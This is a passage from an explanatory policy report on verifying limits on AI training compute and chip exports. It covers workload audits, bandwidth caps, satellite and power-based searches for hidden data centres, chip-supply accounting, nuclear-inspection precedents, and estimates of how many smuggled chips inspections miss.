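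The volume of data is a serious obstacle to recording it. Traffic between servers can reach about 100 gigabytes a second, and links between chips inside a server can be ten times faster. To fit a recorder on those internal links, a manufacturer would have to redesign cutting-edge hardware. Recorders outside the servers are easier to install but miss whatever happens inside each server. The operator would also have to share the keys to any encrypted traffic with the trusted computers. Even with good recordings, proving that the chips ran only the declared code is an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

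Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of interpreting it. The operator would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. Inspectors and cameras would check that nobody had added cables. The operator could still use each group to answer customers' questions, but would have difficulty training a model across many groups.

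As a rough example, say each group of chips may exchange 10 megabytes a second with the outside. If the groups trained a model with 100 billion weights together, each would have to share an adjustment for every weight after each update, or about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per adjustment. One exchange would take more than five hours, and 10,000 would take more than six years. By contrast, a group that wrote 100,000 words or word fragments a second would send well under one megabyte of text each second.

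The limit wouldn't stop a group from training by itself, but 128 of the chips in the earlier example, running at 40% utilisation, would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It would hamper permitted services that produce images or video, because these require far more traffic than text. The method needs no access to code and little new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be one of the most effective options if states need to verify an agreement soon.

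### Objections and the designers' replies

**Trade secrets.** Re-running requires access to code and weights, which companies and governments guard closely. Scher and Thiergart suggest that code and weights could become comparable in sensitivity to the location of nuclear weapons. The usual proposed solution is a trusted cluster. The auditor supplies and runs the computers, while the operator guards the room and checks everything that leaves it, so the auditor can learn the result without taking any files.

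A cheaper alternative is confidential computing, a security feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests on AI systems. The feature works, but it probably isn't secure enough against a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such technology in 2024.

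An auditor can re-run inference only if somebody has kept the customers' requests, but some AI companies let customers choose to have nothing stored. Baker and colleagues suggest storing requests for only a few days, letting large customers keep their own, or exempting small customers. Storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing the data.

Distributed training weakens both accounting and traffic limits. If researchers find ways to train with a hundredth of the traffic, the exchanges that took more than six years in the earlier example would take about 23 days. A violator could also split a run among several sites with 5,000 chips each, and each site's remainder might look harmless. Scher and Thiergart say auditors may have to monitor fairly small data centres and add up their results. That would cost more and subject many more innocent companies to monitoring.

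*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Models can now improve their answers by computing for longer on each request, so a company can gain capability without a larger training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts at a task, mixes the two activities, because generating the attempts is inference. It also makes re-running harder to secure, since the model generates its data as it goes and the auditor can't require a random order for that data in advance.

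Comparing chips' activity with their declared work partly avoids this problem, because the auditor only checks whether the work is on the list, whatever kind it is. But the operator would have to list everything. Kimpson's test involved one small model on one chip, whereas a cloud company might run thousands of models that change every week. Nobody has shown that an auditor could keep her recordings up to date at that scale.

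### Which legal thresholds an audit could enforce

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The Act allows such training, but the developer must notify the European Commission and take safety measures. Re-running could help check the total a developer reports, and compute accounting could show whether a site had enough spare capacity for an unreported run. Neither would be enough at a single site, because the threshold applies to all of a model's training, wherever and whenever it took place. An American executive order of 2023 also used a compute threshold for reporting, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

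The American limit of 12 million TPP on remote access doesn't require a workload audit, because chips count towards it even if the tenant leaves them idle.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems depends more on what the chips do. An operator could claim that a Chinese tenant was recommending products when it was running a chatbot. An auditor could test that claim by re-running a sample of the tenant's work. Power sensors might also help, but neither Gargiulo and Kulp nor Kimpson tested whether the sensors can distinguish a recommender from a chatbot. The part of the rule that covers training models for restricted companies also depends on what the chips do, but the auditor would still have to find out who the model was for.

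## Finding chips and data centres that were never declared

Even perfect inspection of declared data centres cannot detect misuse at undeclared ones. If a company does 90% of its forbidden computing at a secret site, inspectors at its declared sites can find at most the other 10%. Nuclear inspectors ran into this problem in Iraq, and the methods they adopted afterwards are the closest precedent for finding hidden chips.

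### Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material they declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year to check two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These areas covered little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992).

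That November, a British minister told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had not indicated any significant diversion of the material it inspected (Hansard, 1991). Yet Iraq had been trying to develop nuclear weapons. The programme went undetected for a decade, and much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha itself, according to *Timeline IRAQ* (Baute, 2004). Even weekly inspections would have covered only the same few buildings.

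After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and facilities and to admit inspectors. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. When the first team arrived in May 1991, it found bombed buildings that had been stripped of equipment and strewn with debris to hide the removal. But the inspectors noticed that the site at Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, had needed a huge supply of electricity. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied the team's photographs and helped to reveal that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large magnets.

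Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up the buried magnets just after the first team left. A second team tracked the magnets to a military camp, but the Iraqis refused it entry for three days, and by then the magnets were gone. The team next located them at another camp and arrived there without warning. Guards stopped the inspectors at the gate, but two of them climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the equipment. On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq declared three methods of enrichment and almost 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

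### What changed after Iraq

In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its existing agreement. It requires the state to give inspectors more information and access to more places. The agency also began to use satellite images, purchasing records and information from other governments more. Baute regards swipe sampling as one of the most effective new tools. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for tiny particles of nuclear material, which can remain after the equipment is gone.

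These changes allow the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, not only the material it declared. In 2024, it drew this conclusion for 75 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. For another 61 that had an Additional Protocol, it could vouch only for the declared material. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 when the EU addressed the agency's board in 2026. States can decline the protocol, and 47 of the 191 with safeguards agreements did not have one in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA.

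Iran shows both the value and the limits of the newer methods. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concerns undeclared nuclear material and activities at three locations, which the agency believes belonged to a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors found the undeclared sites, but the dispute over them was still open about two decades after the programme ended. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021. The agency's head has said that without Iran's help he cannot provide assurance that its nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful. After the military attacks of June 2025, Iran let inspectors back into almost all its undamaged nuclear facilities, but by November it had not reported on the damaged ones or the material in them, according to the IAEA (2025).

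Searching from a distance can also produce false alarms. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for nearly four years. Baute recalls that during that time governments accepted worst-case readings of vague intelligence. Satellite images were far from enough to settle whether Iraq had resumed its programme, and defectors could embellish their stories. When inspectors returned, they made 247 inspections at 147 sites and reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme. The American-led search after the invasion did not contradict that finding.

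### How large a hidden data centre could be

Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask at what size of site this search stops working. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power as the site. The last column of the table shows how long each site would take to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, if each H100-equivalent ran at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

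| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for so small a building | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls with many cooling units and a substation | 3 days |

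Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 or more chips are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000 figure is weakly supported because it comes from a single test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies can probably find smaller sites than the software can.

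Whether a site that small matters depends on the training limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 29 days. Two other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s almost eight years. Satellite searches could therefore help enforce the higher limit but would often miss a site that could exceed the lower one.

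### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors can also start with the number of chips that exist and subtract the ones they know about:

chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips registered − chips scrapped

Tracking chips could in principle reveal a hidden site of any size, because it depends on noticing missing chips rather than seeing a building. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits.

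Inspectors can check these companies' records against one another. Suppose a factory receives eight million stacks of memory and each chip uses eight. If the factory declares only 900,000 chips, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 800,000 stacks. Scher and colleagues argue that supply records give some assurance even against secret government projects, because these projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

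Current accounts of who owns AI chips are still too incomplete to rule out a large hidden cluster, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

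That limit is optimistic because nobody has yet done the further work. A known owner can also hide chips, as the dispute over Megaspeed's stock shows. Even a million chips, if each matched an H100, would together have about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of. A single site holding them all would need about a gigawatt and would be very hard to conceal, but a violator would probably disperse them, for example across 100 sites of 10,000 chips each.

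Even a 1% error in counting 20.2 million chips is 202,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimated, about a million chips break each year, so owners would have to hand in broken ones here too.

Tracking new chips would at least stop a hidden stock from growing. At the same failure rate, 100,000 chips hidden when an agreement began would fall to about 77,000 working chips after five years. This assumes that no new chips are added, so inspectors would have to be able to follow chips from every advanced factory, including those that supply Chinese designers such as Huawei. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, but they do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's known factories.

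### Electricity, cooling and satellite images

A busy data centre draws a lot of electricity steadily day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. This signal is useful for finding data centres above 10 megawatts, because there are few enough that investigators could look into each one. One estimate puts the number at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, although this is probably an undercount. The signal is less useful at 0.1 megawatts, where there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres among millions of other businesses that use similar amounts of power.

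Some other electricity users, such as bitcoin mines, have the same steady demand as AI data centres, so a secret AI cluster could pass as a bitcoin mine. The US government has identified 137 American bitcoin mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors also need the electricity company's records, which a government hiding its own data centre would be unlikely to hand over. An operator can avoid those records by generating its own power, but generators are often visible from above.

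The AI company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from an aeroplane in 2025 showed 35, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. The site's location was already public, so the case shows that images can expose undeclared equipment at a known site, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

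Cooling equipment is the best visible sign of a data centre. A 10,000-chip site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the power of the computers inside a building from the number and size of the fans on each cooling unit. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to reveal a large data centre inside a supposed warehouse, but not to show that a declared data centre holds 20% more chips than its owner reported.

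The method can also miss big sites. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside, so 10,000 chips should not be treated as a firm limit. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. An operator that wanted to hide could presumably copy the design or put its chips in an old factory that already had a large power supply and cooling towers.

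Researchers usually need a tip to know which satellite images to examine. Epoch AI found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were somewhere in the county. The Federation of American Scientists considers commercial images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch but good for following construction. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres once would cost at least $144 million. Free images show cleared land and large new buildings in less detail, which may be enough to decide where to buy better ones.

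Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The rest may not be hidden, because the researchers focus on large sites and on the United States. Most of the sites they have found belong to companies that made little effort to conceal them, so the estimate is weak evidence of how many secret sites they would find.

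Thermal images can show whether a suspected data centre is operating. SatVu (2025), a company that sells such images, published one of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas that shows the heat from individual parts of the site, such as the cooling systems and substations. Because bitcoin mining also produces heat, a hot building is evidence that machines are running inside, but not that they are AI chips.

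### Planned data centres in western China

Public documents can reveal sites that are too small to stand out in satellite images. Bloomberg found plans for dozens of data centres in western China that could house 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, as Engadget reports. The evidence included investment approvals and tender documents. If there were 40 sites of equal size, each would hold about 2,900 chips and need roughly 3 megawatts, well below the size at which image searches become reliable. (The sites may be very unequal, in which case the largest would be easier to see.)

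The documents showed only what the operators hoped to install. A company may exaggerate its plans to win a local government's approval, and a finished building may be empty or hold permitted chips. American officials now believe that at least 115,000 restricted chips have reached China, according to Engadget, but those chips may not be in these buildings.

Importing the chips broke American rules, so the operators also had little reason to leave them out of paperwork for the Chinese authorities that approved their projects. If China had signed an agreement limiting its own data centres, a company or ministry planning to break it would be much more careful about what it published.

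Investigators can also start from a purchase and look for the data centre it would require. According to officials, OBON, the Bangkok buyer in the alleged Supermicro scheme, needed 100 megawatts of data-centre space when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. A new data centre of that size would have attracted attention, so its absence was a good reason to look for the servers elsewhere.

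### Employees and informants

Building and running a secret data centre takes engineers, electricians, guards and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to set up, because they need no new technology. How well the programmes work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows about an undeclared data centre has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If 20 know, it is 18%. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they all fear the same employer or government, as the miners at Upper Big Branch apparently did. In a country that jails informants, a programme would need to offer them a safe way to leave.

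A single well-placed defector can still prompt major disclosures. In August 1995 the Iraqi general who had supervised the weapons programmes fled the country. Iraq expected him to talk, so it made new declarations and handed over large quantities of documents. It also let inspectors interview all the relevant staff, whereas before they had usually met only a spokesperson for each subject. Interviewing several people separately is useful because, to deceive inspectors, they must all tell the same false story.

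Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and their own informants, without the other government's consent. But they may be unwilling to reveal how they know something, which makes it hard for an international body to judge their claims.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Most of these signals justify a visit but do not prove a violation. A steady 10-megawatt load might be a bitcoin mine, and an informant might be lying. An agreement would therefore need to let inspectors enter undeclared sites at short notice.

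Delaying inspectors would help a violator who had hidden chips, as it helped the Iraqis at the first military camp. A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in 1,250 eight-chip servers, which a well-organised operator might truck away in a few days. The operator could not remove the power connection and cooling equipment as quickly, so inspectors might find an empty hall with a 10-megawatt supply, a clue much like the unexplained electrical equipment at Tarmiya. Inspectors could also watch the roads from above while they waited at the gate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as presumed evidence of a violation, so an operator would gain less by delaying inspectors.

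### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hidden chips are harder to find than nuclear material in some ways. Inspectors can detect uranium work years later from a swipe sample, but AI chips leave no comparable residue. A bomb programme also needs specialised plants, whereas chips can work in ordinary data centres. If a violator spread training across several small sites, inspectors might find the sites without recognising that they belong to the same project.

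The supply of AI chips is easier to control than the supply of uranium. Iraq extracted some of its undeclared uranium from its own phosphate ore, as a by-product of making fertiliser. No country can make an advanced AI chip that way, and every chip can have a serial number from the day it leaves the factory. This is a strong reason to start tracking chips at the factory, before large untraced stocks build up. Searching for those stocks afterwards is much less reliable.

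The amount of computing that inspectors need to find may also keep shrinking, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. The uranium needed for a bomb, by contrast, changes little from year to year. If the computing requirement halved every year, a rule aimed at sites with 10,000 chips would have to cover sites with 1,250 after three years. Many of those would look from above like any other building with large air-conditioning units.

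## Estimating how much inspections miss

An agency knows how many violations its inspectors found, but not how many they missed. If they found 100 and they catch half of all violations, there were 200. If they catch a tenth, there were 1,000. If the number found falls from 100 one year to 60 the next, companies may be behaving better, or there may have been 200 violations in both years, with inspectors catching 50% of them in the first year and 30% in the second.

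The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear power plants, found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by the watchdog group POGO, cites a 1993 report by the NRC's Inspector General in which inspectors said they had been discouraged from finding violations. A lower count in later years would have looked like progress, but such discouragement can lower the count without making any reactor safer. To tell whether a drop reflects fewer violations or less detection, an analyst needs an estimate of the detection rate that doesn't come from the count itself.

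### Comparing inspectors with one another

One such estimate comes from the fact that some inspectors find more than others. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, applied this idea to more than 1,000 NRC inspections. The method, now called detection-controlled estimation, splits the chance of recording a violation into two parts:

chance of recording a violation = chance that one exists × chance that the inspector detects it

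The number of recorded violations depends on both how often plants break the rules and how often the inspector detects it. Suppose one inspector records violations at 30 of 100 plants and a colleague at 15 of 100 similar plants. If nobody steered the worse plants to the first inspector, the two groups should have about the same true violation rate, so she detects violations about twice as often as he does.

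This comparison shows the ratio between the two inspectors' detection rates, but not how high either rate is. If she finds every plant with violations, 30% of plants have them. If she finds half, 60% do, and he finds only a quarter of them. To estimate the rates themselves, the researcher has to make a further assumption, such as how good the best inspectors are or what mathematical form the two probabilities take. Without one, the best inspector's results give only a minimum for the share of plants with violations.

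Feinstein also allowed for violations that persist, since a fault found in June may have been there when another inspector passed the plant in March. He used his models to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how detection rates varied. A ranking based on raw counts would have made plants with weak inspectors look more compliant than they were.

BIS would struggle to copy this with its existing records. Each export control officer covers one region, so an officer who reports twice as many violations as a colleague may be more skilled or may work where smugglers are more active. Rotating officers between regions, or sending the visiting Sentinel teams to randomly selected sites across all regions, would help separate differences in skill from differences in smuggling.

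A more direct approach is to have two teams inspect the same sites without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first team finds 30 violators, the second finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The first team caught 10 of the second team's 20, which suggests it catches about half of all violators. There would then be about 60 in total, of whom 20 escaped both teams. But this works only if escaping one team doesn't make a violator more likely to escape the other. If another 100 violators had fooled both teams with replica servers, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 60.

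### When every auditor misses the same thing

Tax auditors in the United States had trouble detecting evasion by rich taxpayers. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of individual returns to estimate how much income people fail to report. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025; first version 2021) analysed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013 in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*. Auditors detected unreported income equal to 4.0% of true income overall. The figure was between 4% and 5% for most income groups but below 1% for the top 0.01%.

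The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation to correct for what its auditors miss. The correction raises the national estimate from 4.0% to 11%, so the auditors apparently found only about a third of the unreported income. But UNC Tax Center's *New research suggests IRS underestimates tax evasion by wealthiest filers* reports that even after an adjustment for auditors' skill, estimated evasion fell sharply within the top 0.5%. The adjustment relies on differences between auditors, so it can't reveal much about foreign bank accounts if hardly any auditor finds them.

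Guyton and colleagues therefore used evidence from deeper investigations. They looked at taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore assets during an enforcement campaign between 2009 and 2012, and found that random audits had rarely detected offshore evasion when it was present. They also used a smaller programme of random audits of S corporations, private companies whose owners pay the tax on the profits. These companies had failed to report about 20% of their net income. Audits that started from the owner's personal return found only a fifth as much under-reporting in such businesses, because the auditors usually didn't examine the company's accounts.

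Adding estimates of this hidden income raised total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but raised the top 1%'s share of that total, originally 11.4%, by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because there is too little data to correct the figures exactly. The researchers stress that the weakness was in the audit procedures of those years, not in the random selection of taxpayers.

Researchers suggest that rich taxpayers hide more because concealment has a fixed cost, which is worth paying only when there is a lot to hide. Chip smugglers face similar incentives. Building replicas and forging leases would hardly be worthwhile to steal one $300,000 server, but the cost is trivial for someone diverting $500 million worth of servers.

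Inspectors could therefore catch many of the smugglers but find few of the smuggled chips. Suppose that 100 small smugglers take 50 chips each and two large ones take 25,000 each. If inspectors catch half of the small smugglers and neither of the large ones, they catch 49% of the smugglers but find only 2,500 of the 55,000 chips, or less than 5%. Anyone who publishes a detection rate should state whether it is the share of smugglers caught or the share of chips found.

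BIS could estimate what its ordinary checks miss by repeating some of them in much greater depth. Suppose officers check 400 buyers at random and find eight violators. BIS then picks a random 50 of the 392 buyers that passed and has specialists test the chips, call the landlord and follow the payments. If the specialists find three more violators, the ordinary checks probably missed about 24 among the 392 and caught roughly a quarter of all violators.

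Three is a small number, so the true recognition rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 62%. A few hundred deep investigations would narrow this, but each might take weeks. Even the specialists would miss some violations, so this method would tend to overstate how good the ordinary checks are.

### Planting violations

Testers who plant violations themselves know what an inspection should find. GAO ran such a test on American export controls between May 2008 and June 2009. It invented a company, the people who ran it and their mailboxes, and set out to buy 12 different military or dual-use items (dual-use items have both civilian and military uses), according to a statement at a 2009 House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing. Ensign's *GAO Finds Gap in U.S. Export Controls* reports that the purchases included accelerometers used in guided bombs and gyroscope chips used to steer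 missiles.

GAO then worked with foreign law-enforcement officials to test whether the items could leave the United States. It mailed dummy versions to a country known as a transit point for terrorist groups and for governments seeking sensitive technology, and nobody stopped them. Enforcement officials replied that they could not search every package and person leaving the United States, according to Citizens Trade Campaign's *GAO Finds Sensitive U.S. Technology Can Be Exported Easily and Legally* (2011).

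That reply is fair. When a parcel gets through unopened, that is evidence about how parcels are selected for inspection, but not about whether inspectors would recognize the contents. GAO also tested only sellers and the screening of exports, not the officers who make end-use checks abroad. The result is good evidence that a front company could get past those controls in 2009, but it does not show whether an officer would notice a fake server during an inspection.

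With help from a few cooperative buyers, BIS could test fairly cheaply how much its inspections miss. Some sites would have replica servers, some would have genuine servers with the wrong serial numbers, and some would have nothing wrong. The officers would not know which visits were tests. Any problems they reported at the sites with nothing wrong would be false alarms. Testers could also put a false shipping record in a case file to see whether the specialist or supervisor in Washington notices it.

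If officers caught 30 of 50 planted violations, their recognition rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Very small tests are imprecise enough that officers who missed all 12 planted violations could still have a true recognition rate as high as 22%. The tests also cover only the tricks that the testers think of. A score of 60% against replicas that don't switch on is little help in estimating how often officers would catch working servers with copied serial numbers.

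### How many chips smugglers have moved

The remaining way to estimate what inspections miss is to compare what inspectors found with an independent estimate of the total. Several such estimates now exist for smuggled AI chips, though none is very precise.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The researchers modelled the two smuggling routes described earlier, shell companies and real cloud companies that act as fronts. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for uncertain quantities, such as the number of fronts or the size of an order, to produce a range of totals. As a rough check, they found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The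 sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable.

The most detailed newer estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers smuggling through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total AI computing power, and its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two calculations:

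- The diversion calculation starts with alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It discounts them for false or exaggerated claims, then scales them up for cases that nobody has noticed. The median is about 530,000.
- The resale calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sells, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is about 700,000.

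The similar results are encouraging, but the published estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took much of its resale calculation from CNAS. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, also started from the CNAS figure for 2024. A mistake in the CNAS model could therefore appear in all three estimates.

Trade records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so importers have little reason to hide them, while exporters do. But national trade records often disagree, and smuggled AI chips can't explain every gap. China's and America's figures for Chinese exports to the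 United States differed by $112 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026).

The press figures are harder to assess. The Information's report of 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion relies on two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive (Grunewald 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). Reuters could not verify the report (Outlook India, *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*). Unnamed sources said American officials believe China has smuggled at least 115,000 chips, but no method for the estimate was published.

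| Source | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Model of two smuggling routes |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases and grey-market sales |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion of servers through Malaysia | Gap between two countries' trade records |
| Engadget, relaying Bloomberg | Up to October 2026 | More than 115,000 chips | Unnamed officials |
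| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | 56 chips, plus 50 shipments worth $13.4 million | Purchase and trade records that name the chips |

C4ADS's total is tiny because the group counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and its records of purchases by Chinese universities cover about six months. C4ADS believes its findings are almost certainly an understatement.

### Why the cases don't give a detection rate

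The alleged smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. This is 43% of the estimated total of 660,000 H100-equivalents, but the share is anywhere from 18% to 97% across Epoch AI's range for the total. The 43% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much smuggling comes to light.

Even that wide range is misleading, because the total depends partly on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI assumed a median of about 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, though a footnote gives 60% as the upper end. It based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Dividing the cases by the total therefore partly reproduces the rate Epoch AI assumed.

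The estimated detection rate also depends on what counts as a detected chip. Almost 40% of the alleged total comes from 50,000 units that were missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. Nvidia says it later found them, and excluding them lowers the detection rate from 43% to 26%. Half of the total comes from the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors allege that servers worth $2.5 billion were diverted but specify only $510 million worth that reached China. Counting only the 1,776 H100s in a case where a plea deal supports the number would give a detection rate of 0.3%.

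New cases keep changing the numerator, which counts the chips in known smuggling cases. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a Californian supplier accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). One alleged shipment contained 27 servers worth $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Adding these chips to the count would require knowing which year each shipment left and which chips it contained, because a newer chip can count as two or more H100-equivalents and an older one as about a third.

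More importantly, many cases did not begin with an inspection. The Taiwanese coastguard was investigating drugs when it found the scheme involving 74 servers. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring systems flagged suspicious activity, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The on-site check with Singaporean police followed in June 2025. In October 2026 Malaysian customs seized 30 servers declared as electronic components at Kuala Lumpur airport. These cases belong in a detection rate for enforcement as a whole, but including them in a rate for inspections would overstate how much inspections detect.

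One arrest can also reveal years of earlier shipments. If a smuggler sends 20 shipments and investigators catch him on the last one, all 20 count as detected, although 19 arrived. The share of smuggled chips that is eventually discovered may therefore be much higher than the chance that any one shipment is intercepted.

A better estimate would start with servers known to have been smuggled into China and check how many of them inspectors had already flagged. Suppose investigators found the serial numbers of 200 such servers in sellers' photographs, loan documents and warranty records. If inspectors had already reported 30 of them as missing or suspicious, inspections would have detected 15% of the sample. This estimate would be too high or too low if openly advertised servers differ from those that buyers import quietly, but it would not depend on a guess about the total number of smuggled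 servers.

The investigators should choose chip models that US officials have not approved for export to China. The US government has allowed H200 sales to China since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 have entered the mainland since then, so an H200 in a Chinese data centre is no longer clear evidence of smuggling. The US government may have better information than any of these researchers. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the government secretly maintains a credible estimate of China's computing power.

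### Measures to replace visit counts

The title of GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) described post-shipment checks as providing "limited assurance" that buyers were using dual-use goods properly. The number of checks each year can't show whether that has changed. The six measures below would be more informative, though an agency or a buyer could manipulate each of them.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How someone could game it | Protection |
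|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Chips on the inspection list divided by chips that manufacturers delivered | Leave scrapped chips on the list, or exempt awkward buyers from the total | Take deliveries from the manufacturers' records and remove dead entries |
| Violation rate in a random sample | Violations found divided by sites drawn | Replace difficult sites with easy ones, or look less carefully | An outside body draws the sites and accounts for every one |
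| Recognition in planted tests | Planted violations caught divided by those planted | Use obvious fakes, or warn the officers | An outside body designs the tests and publishes false alarms too |
| Unverified share | Checks that officers could not complete divided by all checks | Rate a locked room as favourable, or visit only cooperative buyers | A second team revisits some favourable sites |
| Time from diversion to discovery | Months between the chips leaving and the agency learning of it | Ignore old cases, or record a later date for the diversion | Use shipping dates and publish the age of every case |
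| Follow-up completed | Problems resolved by a deadline divided by problems found | Close cases without investigating them | Outsiders review a random sample of closed cases |

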